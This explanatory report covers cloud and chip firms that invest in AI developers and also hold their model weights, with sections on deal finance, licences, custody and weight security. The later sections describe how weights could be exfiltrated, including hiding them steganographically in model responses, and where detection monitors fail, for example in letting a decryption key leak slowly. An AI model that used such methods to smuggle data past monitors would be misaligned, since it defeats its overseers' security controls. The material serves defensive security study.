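# Cloud and chip companies as investors that also hold an AI developer's model weights

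## Model weights, cloud hosting and investment repaid in computing

The best-known developers of AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of the computing power they use to build and run those models. They rent it mostly from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access over a network to servers in data centres. Since 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, cloud companies have also bought shares in developers, and the developers have promised to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, reported that three such partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic) had involved more than $20 billion of investment by January 2025.

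A cloud or chip company that invests in an AI developer owns part of it and may also run the servers that hold the developer's most valuable asset, its model weights.

### What weights are

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude consists of a program that sets out a long series of multiplications and additions, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. A model has billions or trillions of weights, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), and they determine its outputs.

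Training sets these numbers. At the start they are random, and the model produces gibberish. The developer's computers then feed it enormous amounts of text, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the weights encode what the model can do. RAND, an American research institute, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

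Once a model is trained, anyone with its weights, the program that applies them and suitable chips can run it without the training data or the months of computation that training took. People do this with open-weights models, whose developers publish the weights and code online for others to download and run on their own machines. The developers in the FTC study did not release their leading models this way. Outsiders sent questions to a server and received answers, but did not receive the weights.

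Copying a model's weights also costs far less than training the model. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of the models then in training at close to $1 billion. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary storage drive. Whoever takes the weights gets, in RAND's words, "direct access to the crown jewels" of the developer's work. They would still lack the developer's staff, data and next model, and would need a great many chips to serve millions of users, though a cloud company already has those chips.

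Developers use compute (the processing capacity of specialised chips in data centres) for training and inference, and both require the model's weights to be on the machine. In training, thousands of chips each work on a share of the calculation and constantly exchange results, and the system saves copies of the weights to storage so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The chips go through the weights again for each fragment of text the model produces, so the servers keep the weights in memory, and a busy service needs many such copies running at once. A developer can encrypt the stored file, but the weights must be decrypted before ordinary chips can calculate with them.

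### Owning, licensing and holding

Talk of a cloud company's "stake" in a model can run together four things that the law and the engineering keep apart.

Shares give their holder part-ownership of a company, with a claim on its value and sometimes a vote, but no right to its assets. A shareholder in an airline, for example, cannot take away an aircraft. Cloud investors often have no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes a class of stock that has no votes except where the law requires them. The holders of this stock are mainly "strategic business partners".

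The FTC staff treat models, training methods and source code as the developer's intellectual property, and buying shares in the developer does not transfer ownership of it.

A licence to the weights is a contractual right to use the developer's models, such as by selling access to them or building them into other products. FTC staff found that several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, sometimes with rights to test or commercialise it. Such rights can be broad. In November 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". A narrower licence may let a company use a model only through the developer's own servers, so the company never holds a copy.

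Custody means physical and administrative control of the machines that store or process the weights, whoever owns the weights. It gives a company access to the weights but not permission to use them. A warehouse has custody of its customers' goods in much the same sense. Unlike taking goods from a warehouse, however, copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

The host's control depends on the service. When a developer rents bare servers, its own engineers install and administer the software, and the host controls the building, the hardware and the underlying systems. In a managed model service, such as Bedrock from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the host operates the model itself and sells access to its own customers. *Data protection*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, says that the developer delivers its model to AWS, and Bedrock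 copies the developer's inference and training software into a separate account for each developer in each region. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. AWS presents this as a protection for customers, because the developer cannot read their prompts. The developer also cannot read Bedrock's logs of what happens in the account.

### How the money goes round

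In a compute-for-equity deal the developer gives up shares and commits itself to buying the investor's compute, or takes its payment in compute directly. The version with cash runs as follows:

1. The investor pays the developer, at once or in instalments.
2. The developer issues shares, or notes that can convert into shares later. Amazon has held much of its stake in Anthropic as such notes, as Fortune (2026) reported.
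3. The developer promises to spend at least a certain sum on the investor's cloud over a certain number of years.
4. The developer trains and runs its models there and pays the bills, and the cash returns to the investor as revenue.

The FTC staff call this "circular spending". One cloud company said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate because different teams had negotiated them. But in internal documents, several companies appear to have regarded the two as linked, and one listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. In later contracts, the link is part of the terms. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports from the S-1 that a further $15 billion from Amazon becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. Anthropic also owes Amazon a minimum amount whether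 or not it uses the machines.

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, including $4 billion that November, so its earlier investment was $4 billion. In return for that earlier investment, according to press reports cited by FTC staff, a September 2023 contract required Anthropic to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. The contract's prices are not public, so this example assumes a 50% profit margin, meaning that each dollar of cloud sales costs Amazon 50 cents in chips, buildings, electricity and staff.

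| Item | Amazon's cash |
|---|---|
| Payment for the shares | −$4 billion |
| Anthropic's spending on AWS | +$4 billion |
| Cost of supplying the compute (assumed 50%) | −$2 billion |
| Net cash cost of the shares | −$2 billion |

On this assumption, Amazon gets $4 billion worth of shares for $2 billion. In general, if the investment is I, the committed spending is S and the investor's margin on that spending is m, the shares cost the investor I − mS. Anthropic receives $4 billion and spends $4 billion on five years of computing, so it has in effect paid for the computing in shares.

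The net cost of the shares depends heavily on Amazon's margin. FTC staff found that partner developers received discounts significantly larger than some advertised ones, which would reduce that margin. The shares cost $3 billion if the margin is 25% and the full $4 billion if there is no margin. Timing also matters, because Amazon pays early and earns its profit over five years. If it earns $0.4 billion a year, that profit is worth about $1.5 billion at the outset at a 10% discount rate, and the shares then cost about $2.5 billion.

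A more basic objection is that Amazon might have been able to rent the same chips to somebody else at the same margin. It would then have earned the $2 billion without Anthropic, and the shares would have been no bargain. This is a serious possibility during a shortage, and in October 2024 Amazon told investors that almost everyone had less AI capacity than demand for it. The deal saves Amazon money only to the extent that it brings in business Amazon would not otherwise have had.

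As an AI developer grows, it relies less on its investors' money to pay for computing. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, so investors or lenders had to cover the gap. A year later, those costs had fallen to 55% of revenue. Anthropic's spending commitment to Amazon has grown to $110 billion, several times what Amazon has invested. Most of that money will have to come from Anthropic's customers, which makes Amazon more a supplier with a very large guaranteed order than an investor getting its own money back.

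### Why both sides agree

Training a leading model requires more compute than a developer can pay for from its sales, and few companies can supply either the compute or the money. Cloud companies were by far the largest source of both for the developers that the FTC studied. During the 2023 shortage, cash alone did not always secure AI chips. Some developers waited months for them, and one told reporters that access was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. A partnership gave the developer priority access, often at a discount and with help from the cloud company's engineers.

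Cloud hosting brought AI developers customers, because large businesses already buy software through their cloud provider and can easily adopt a model in its catalogue. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

These deals make developers dependent on their cloud and chip suppliers. Software for one company's chips may not run on another's, and a developer that has promised years of spending cannot easily leave. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its cloud suppliers are also competitors and could put their own need for compute first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The FTC staff could not tell whether developers might have obtained the same capital and machines without the deals' other terms.

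The investor's shares gain value if the developer succeeds, and the cloud contract reduces the loss if it fails. One cloud company in the FTC study reasoned internally that it could resell the infrastructure it built for its partner or use it itself. The contract also justifies building data centres on a scale that a cloud company might not otherwise risk. A demanding customer also helps the cloud company improve its own chips. Anthropic's engineers, for example, work with Amazon's on Trainium, an AI processor that Amazon designs. At least one cloud company wanted its partnership partly to make sure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips.

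The guarantee gives a right to payment but, as Zinner notes, does not ensure that the developer will have the money when the bill is due. If Anthropic had run short of money, Amazon would have faced an unpaid cloud bill and a falling share price at the same time.

### Shares and custody compared

Share ownership and custody of model weights each occur without the other, though news reports usually mention them together. Sequoia Capital co-led Anthropic's 2026 funding round, according to AlgeriaTech. The venture capital firm owns shares but does not run a cloud.

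Forlini and Zinner, going through the S-1, both name Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers and shareholders, but SpaceX only as a supplier. Early in 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and with it Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. In May Anthropic agreed to use Colossus 1 to answer requests from Claude's paying subscribers, according to xAI and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Answering requests requires the model's weights, so this work puts Claude's weights on a direct rival's machines. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that these two competitors provide more than half of SpaceX's income.

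| | Custody of the weights | No custody |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares in Anthropic** | Amazon | Sequoia Capital |
| **No shares** | SpaceX | (ordinary customers, who see only the model's answers) |

Amazon and Sequoia both profit if Anthropic's value rises, but only Amazon operates servers with Claude's weights on them, so comparing the two helps show the effect of custody. Amazon and SpaceX both have custody, but a fall in Anthropic's value costs Amazon part of its investment, while SpaceX could lose a tenant. This second comparison helps show the effect of owning shares. Both comparisons are imperfect because some of Amazon's power over Anthropic comes from other contracts, under which it sells Claude through Bedrock, lends Anthropic money and develops chips with it.

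## Which investors hold which developers' weights, and on what terms

By late 2026 Amazon, Google and Microsoft each owned part of Anthropic and also rented it machines that run its Claude models. Microsoft and Amazon had the same two roles at OpenAI. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had invested in both developers but mainly sold hardware to them or their cloud providers. Of these investors, only Microsoft has announced a licence covering the weights of a leading developer, OpenAI.

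Anthropic's terms are the better documented of the two because the company had to publish many of its contracts to list its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. It filed its S-1 on 26 October and amended it until 17 November, the day before it priced the shares. The amendments changed some terms. In the first version, Anthropic's minimum spending with Google was about $114.5 billion. In the amended filing of 2 November, it was $121.3 billion, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

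### Anthropic's investors

Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by the time of the listing and owned 14.6% of it, according to the final prospectus (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). At the offering price of $83 a share, that stake was worth about $161 billion. Amazon made its 2023 and 2024 investments through convertible notes, which it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, well below the offering price (Technopolis News, 2026, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*).

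Amazon still holds many of these notes. Its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12%. Amazon can waive the cap but chose not to for the offering. The cap is presumably based on a broader count of Anthropic's shares than the 14.6% figure, since Amazon would otherwise have exceeded it already. If Amazon waived the cap and exchanged every note, it would own 23.6% of the company.

Until Amazon exchanges the notes, it is also one of Anthropic's lenders. The notes bear no interest. Zinner explains that when they fall due, Amazon can take repayment in cash or subtract the debt from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. At the end of September, Amazon valued its shares and notes together at $238.7 billion. *Adding it Up* (from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that this is more than twice the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon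 by April 2036. It also found that Anthropic valued the same notes at $15.7 billion less than Amazon did on the same day, so any valuation of the stake is approximate.

Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the listing and bought roughly $10 billion of shares alongside it in a private placement, a sale of shares outside the public offering. This left Google with a 13.4% stake. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies paid about $26.0 billion in the placement for non-voting stock at the public offering price: the chip designers AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia, the memory maker Micron, an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and Google and Microsoft. Anthropic can ask Google to invest up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, but Google's purchase at the listing reduces that limit by up to $10 billion. Anthropic has committed to minimum spending with Google from April 2026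 to July 2033.

Microsoft's holding appears to be much smaller. When it and Nvidia announced a partnership with Anthropic in November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. A year later, Google and Nvidia each took $10 billion of the private placement. Nvidia's $10 billion bought roughly 0.9% of Anthropic. That left about $6 billion for Microsoft and four others to share, enough to buy only about half a percent of the company in total. Microsoft is also a supplier to Anthropic, which must spend at least $44.9 billion with it by May 2033.

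According to Zinner, Anthropic can end one of these three cloud contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach, although Anthropic can cancel any capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

### Why the shares carry so little control

Amazon's and Google's shares are all Class N stock, which carries no ordinary votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who controls the company. A firm owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A Class N share generally becomes a voting share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon would have to sell a share before anyone could vote with it.

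The lack of votes also affects what Anthropic has to disclose. Companies going public in the United States must list their principal shareholders and their dealings with related parties, but whether a large shareholder counts under either rule depends on its voting stock. Cape Fear Advisors noted that because Amazon and Google own non-voting stock, Anthropic's largest relationships fall outside the sections meant to show such ties. The details appear in the descriptions of its contracts and in the documents attached to the filing.

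Those contracts give the investors some influence without a vote. Google can defer part of its further financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon's further financing depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes up. Outsiders cannot judge how demanding these conditions are because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets, capacity thresholds and chip prices (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

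In the risk factors section of its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that they may favour rival developers in which they have invested, and may learn things about its operations that help their own products. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they list dangers that have never materialised, so the passage is weak evidence that any cloud company has misused its position. But the conflict of interest is real, because Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in OpenAI.

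### OpenAI's investors

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. It committed $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion by 30 June 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business-news service Yicai. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since issued shares to other investors, so Microsoft's percentage has probably fallen. Microsoft does not control the board, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors.

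As part of the same agreement, OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In the quarter to 30 September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That is almost as much in three months as Microsoft had invested in OpenAI over seven years, although Microsoft also had to pay for the machines.

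Amazon became an investor in OpenAI much later, announcing in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion. By the end of July it had paid the full amount and held about 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which relays a Financial Times report. OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Data-centre companies measure capacity by electrical power, and 2 gigawatts is about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Trainium chips run in Amazon's data centres, so if OpenAI runs its models on them, Amazon will have the weights of two rival developers on its servers while owning part of both companies.

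In the same funding round, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was already one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. To win OpenAI as a customer, AMD gave it the right in October 2025 to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages, as OpenAI installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. The agreement gave AMD no stake in OpenAI.

| Investor and developer | Money invested | Stake | Developer's compute commitment | Hosts weights? |
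|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6% (23.6% with all notes) | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Yes |
| Google in Anthropic | About $33 billion | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Yes |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion promised in 2025, plus part of $6 billion at the listing | Small | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Yes |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion promised in 2025, plus $10 billion at the listing | About 0.9% from the listing purchase | Mostly indirect, through cloud hosts | No |
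| Microsoft in OpenAI | $11.9 billion by June 2026 | Roughly 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion more of Azure services | Yes, and has a licence |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion | About 5% | 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity planned | Yes, for work on Trainium |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion agreed in 2026 | Not stated | Mostly indirect, through cloud hosts | No |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | $30 billion agreed in 2026, after earlier investments | Not stated | None as a cloud provider | No |
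| AMD and OpenAI | None under the 2025 deal | None under the 2025 deal | Up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips | No |

### Why a chip seller normally has no custody

A chip maker ships its chips to a cloud company or developer, which installs them in servers before anyone loads model weights into their memory. The chip maker's staff do not usually operate those servers or have accounts on them. Nvidia can therefore own shares in Anthropic and design chips that run Claude without ever receiving a copy of the model. Chip makers do keep one kind of technical power after the sale, because they hold the cryptographic keys that approve the chips' built-in software.

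Leasing makes it less obvious who holds the weights, because the chip company still owns the hardware while the developer uses it. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent. Rijo reports that these notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. At that rate, $1 billion of rent grows into a debt of about $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom is a shareholder, a lender and the owner of the machines, but custody of the weights still depends on whose staff run the data centre.

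Google both designs chips and runs a cloud, and a developer can spend money on its chips without Google hosting the model. Anthropic's filing describes more than $750 billion of computing deals, and more of that money goes to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft, according to *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026). Anthropic expects to pay between $125 billion and $150 billion for further capacity on Google's chips, which Google and other companies will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Where another company runs the servers, that company will have custody of the weights.

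### Rented capacity

A host holding a developer's weights has the least control when the developer rents its machines and runs its own software on them. The developer's engineers copy the weights to the machines, usually as an encrypted file, and their program decrypts the weights and loads them into the chips. The engineers also decide who may log in to the software, which version of the model runs and when to delete it.

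Most of Anthropic's large computing contracts appear to be of this type. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more and notes that the cloud providers own the data centres and processors that run its models. Anthropic therefore depends on these providers even to serve customers who buy Claude directly from it.

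There are more hosts than investors. Anthropic has contracts with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a company best known for delivering web pages quickly. Outsiders cannot easily compile a full list of hosts. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 supply, investment or hosting relationships, only four of which were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. For example, Akamai disclosed its contract, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. These documents are meant to give shareholders financial information, and securities law does not require a developer to list every place it keeps its weights.

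#### SpaceX as a host and competitor

SpaceX's contract with Anthropic, which began in May 2026 with the Colossus 1 data centre, is the clearest case of custody by a rival. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, traced its growth through both companies' filings:

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month |
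| Most that Anthropic would pay | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice to leave | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |

The June terms covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 1 and a second site, Colossus II. By October there were two agreements, and either company can end each one with 90 days' notice after its initial period. The earliest possible end dates are therefore in April and at the end of May 2027. Anthropic would reach the $120.5 billion maximum only if both agreements ran into 2029. By contrast, Anthropic cannot leave its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft at will.

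SpaceX has played down its dependence on the deal. In June its lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to argue this, because it would have had to publish the contract if its business depended substantially on Anthropic. In the third quarter one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion. SpaceX may still have been right that it could find another customer during a chip shortage.

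Anthropic would probably find it harder to leave SpaceX. It has signed up for $213.8 billion of other capacity under contracts that are conditional or that one side can terminate, but it expects only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*. Its firmer contracts with other suppliers will bring more capacity in the meantime. If it did leave, its engineers would have to delete the weights before SpaceX took over the servers, perhaps to train Grok.

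On the public evidence, SpaceX has custody of Claude's weights but owns no shares in Anthropic, so its only stake in the company's success is the rent it collects. SpaceX was not among the seven buyers in the November placement, and Anthropic's warning about suppliers that are also investors lists only Amazon, Google and Microsoft. SpaceX could still have bought a small number of shares without appearing in the prospectus, or bought some on the stock market since.

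### Managed model services

A managed model service gives the host more control, because the host runs both the model and the machine. On Amazon's Bedrock, the best documented example, the developer cannot access the accounts where its model runs.

Under a rental contract, the developer's engineers run the software that uses the weights and can log who opens them. On Bedrock, Amazon's staff do this, so the developer has to rely on Amazon's word and on whatever audits the contract allows.

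Other clouds need not follow Amazon's design. Google sells Claude through its own managed service, Vertex AI, and runs the model on its own servers. When Microsoft added Claude to its model catalogue, Foundry, in November 2025, the models at first ran on Anthropic's infrastructure while Azure handled access and billing, according to Anthropic's technical documentation. Microsoft could therefore sell Claude without having the weights on its own servers.

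Sales through the cloud companies are a poor measure of who holds a developer's weights. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The marketplaces bill the customers and pass the money on after taking a fee. Some of those customers used a model the cloud company was running, but others may have used one Anthropic was running on rented machines.

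Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models as a managed service. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) described that January, OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models, ran only on Azure. OpenAI has since gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud. If it puts its models into services like Bedrock, more companies will run them and hold their weights.

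### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's weights

A licence gives a host the right to use weights for its own purposes, which neither of the previous arrangements does. Microsoft obtained its first major licence from OpenAI in September 2020, when it announced exclusive rights to GPT-3, a language model that everyone else could use only through OpenAI's servers. By January 2025 Microsoft's rights covered OpenAI's models and infrastructure, which it could build into products such as Copilot, its AI assistant.

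The October 2025 agreement divided OpenAI's technology into categories and gave Microsoft different rights to each. Several of these rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI claimed to have reached AGI, an independent panel was to verify the claim.

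- **Models and products:** Microsoft keeps its rights through 2032, including to models that OpenAI develops after AGI.
- **Research:** Microsoft has rights to the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first.
- **Consumer hardware:** Microsoft has no rights to the devices that OpenAI is developing.

OpenAI stated that the research category "does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code", and that Microsoft retains its rights to these. These include nearly everything a company needs to run a model without OpenAI's help. The architecture describes how the calculations fit together, the weights are the numbers they use, the inference code runs them, and the fine-tuning code allows further training for a particular task.

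OpenAI placed models "intended for internal deployment or research only" in the agreement's research category, even though it excluded weights from that category, which makes the terms for those models' weights harder to interpret. The most natural reading is that Microsoft may use the weights of released models through 2032, but that its rights to a model OpenAI keeps for itself could end by 2030. This matters because a developer's unreleased models are often its most capable.

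The agreement also permitted Microsoft to build AGI with OpenAI's technology. If it did so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as far above the size of the systems then used for leading models. Microsoft's rights therefore went well beyond storing or reselling OpenAI's models. The UK competition authority's March 2025 decision on the partnership predated this agreement and considered only Microsoft's earlier rights.

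In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to others. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. The announcement does not mention the weights separately, but it does not withdraw the rights to them that OpenAI had confirmed six months earlier.

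The amendment reduced Microsoft's role as OpenAI's host more than its rights as a licensee. OpenAI may now serve its products from other companies' data centres, although Azure remains its primary cloud. If OpenAI moved most of its work elsewhere, Microsoft would still keep its licence until the end of 2032. Amazon can host OpenAI's models on its Trainium chips, but neither company has announced a licence that would let Amazon use the weights for itself.

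The reported terms of Anthropic's agreements include no licence to Claude's weights like the one OpenAI gave Microsoft. Amazon and Google hold the weights to train, run or sell Claude on Anthropic's behalf, and as far as the public terms show, they would need Anthropic's permission to do anything else with them. But Anthropic has blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements in the filing, so they could contain a narrower right, such as permission to test a model or adapt it to Amazon's chips.

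## What a company that runs the servers can do and a shareholder cannot

Amazon and Google may have no contractual right to use Claude for themselves, but their staff maintain machines that run it. With or without permission, a cloud host can copy the weights, change the model that customers receive or stop running it. A shareholder that wants something from a developer has to ask the developer's managers, vote if its shares allow it, go to court or sell its shares. Governments can also order a host to do things that an ordinary investor has no power to do.

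### From storage to the chip

Between uses, the weights sit on the host's storage system, usually as an encrypted file. A technician who removes a drive gets only scrambled data. Reading the file requires a key, which cloud customers often keep in a key-management service that the host runs. A developer can keep the key elsewhere, but must release it to the server whenever it loads the model.

The server fetches the file over the data centre's internal network and decrypts it in main memory. Its ordinary processor then passes the weights to the AI chips. A terabyte of weights doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so the software splits them among several chips, which exchange results over short, fast links.

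| Stage | State of the weights | Host staff with access |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Storage administrators; technicians who replace drives |
| Key-management service | The service holds the key to the file | Security engineers, if the host runs the service |
| Internal network | Usually encrypted | Network engineers |
| Server's main memory | Readable on an ordinary server | Engineers who maintain the underlying software; technicians in the building |
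| Chip memory and links between chips | Readable on ordinary chips | Engineers who maintain the chips' built-in software; technicians in the building |

The underlying software includes the programs that start the machine and divide it among customers. On a managed model service such as Bedrock, the staff who operate the model also have access.

A large cloud company divides these jobs among many people, few of whom could read a customer's weights in their normal work. But the company controls every stage, and its executives decide who gets which permissions. Precautions against one dishonest technician therefore protect much less against a decision by those executives.

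Secure hardware can limit the host's access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and encrypt them again before anything leaves it. The researchers found that commercial chips available in March 2026 still fell short of this.

### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, a common speed for a single server's network connection, copying it out of the data center would take 800 seconds.

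| Speed of outgoing connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |

Weights stored at two bytes each would take twice as long to transfer. Compression would shorten these times, which is the subject of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a very fast leak of model weights is over before people can intervene, while one lasting days or weeks gives a security team a chance to stop it. If a leak takes years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time it finishes.

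Several security proposals limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues propose a limit built into the hardware as a last line of defence, because it holds even if nobody notices a theft. It works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

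A limit on outgoing traffic protects model weights much less when the suspect is the host, which runs the network. The host's engineers configure the equipment that applies the limit and keep the logs that would record a breach. They could also copy the weights to another machine in the same building, which the limit would not prevent. The limit still hinders an outside hacker, or a single employee with no authority over the network. To restrain the host, the developer would need to control and inspect the limiting equipment in the host's building.

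#### Weights hidden in answers

Even a strict limit on outgoing data has to let the model's responses through. An attacker who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking responses (steganography). Rinberg and colleagues consider a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out about 1,000 gigabytes of responses a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would need about one day to steal the weights. Their defence recomputes responses on a separate, trusted machine and looks for words the model would have been unlikely to produce. In their tests, this cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, so the theft would take more than 200 days.

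Later work made it practical to run such checks after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit. But *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that some attacks escaped detection for 250 responses by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or piece of a word). At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the terabyte of weights would take about 270 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit key that decrypts them would take only about 8,500. The method therefore gives the key much less protection than the weights.

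This defence is suited to stopping a hacker who has taken over a server. A host would have more direct ways to take the weights, though that doesn't mean it would steal from a developer it partly owns.

### Security standards for weights

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels according to the attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
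| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts broadly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

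Cloud hosting makes the insider problem at SL3 harder. A developer can choose, train and monitor its own employees. The host's employees are also insiders in practice, since they have access to the machines, but another company hires and supervises them.

RAND's scheme includes "vetting of investors and other positions of influence" at security level 4 (SL4). The measure addresses the risk that an investor might put pressure on a developer's managers or staff. RAND lists it under organisational policy, separately from the controls on machines and buildings, and an investor that also hosts the weights would need both kinds of scrutiny.

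RAND also warned that strong security around one copy of the weights does not help if a less secure copy exists. A developer with four hosts has at least four sets of machines to protect, and a thief can target the least secure set.

Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force have since begun turning SL5 into detailed requirements. The task force is a non-profit group that draws on security staff from AI developers and data-centre companies, and it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. It places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave must stay within one building, built to the rules US intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms. The draft also limits outgoing transfers, and any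 transfer above the limit has to travel on an encrypted drive.

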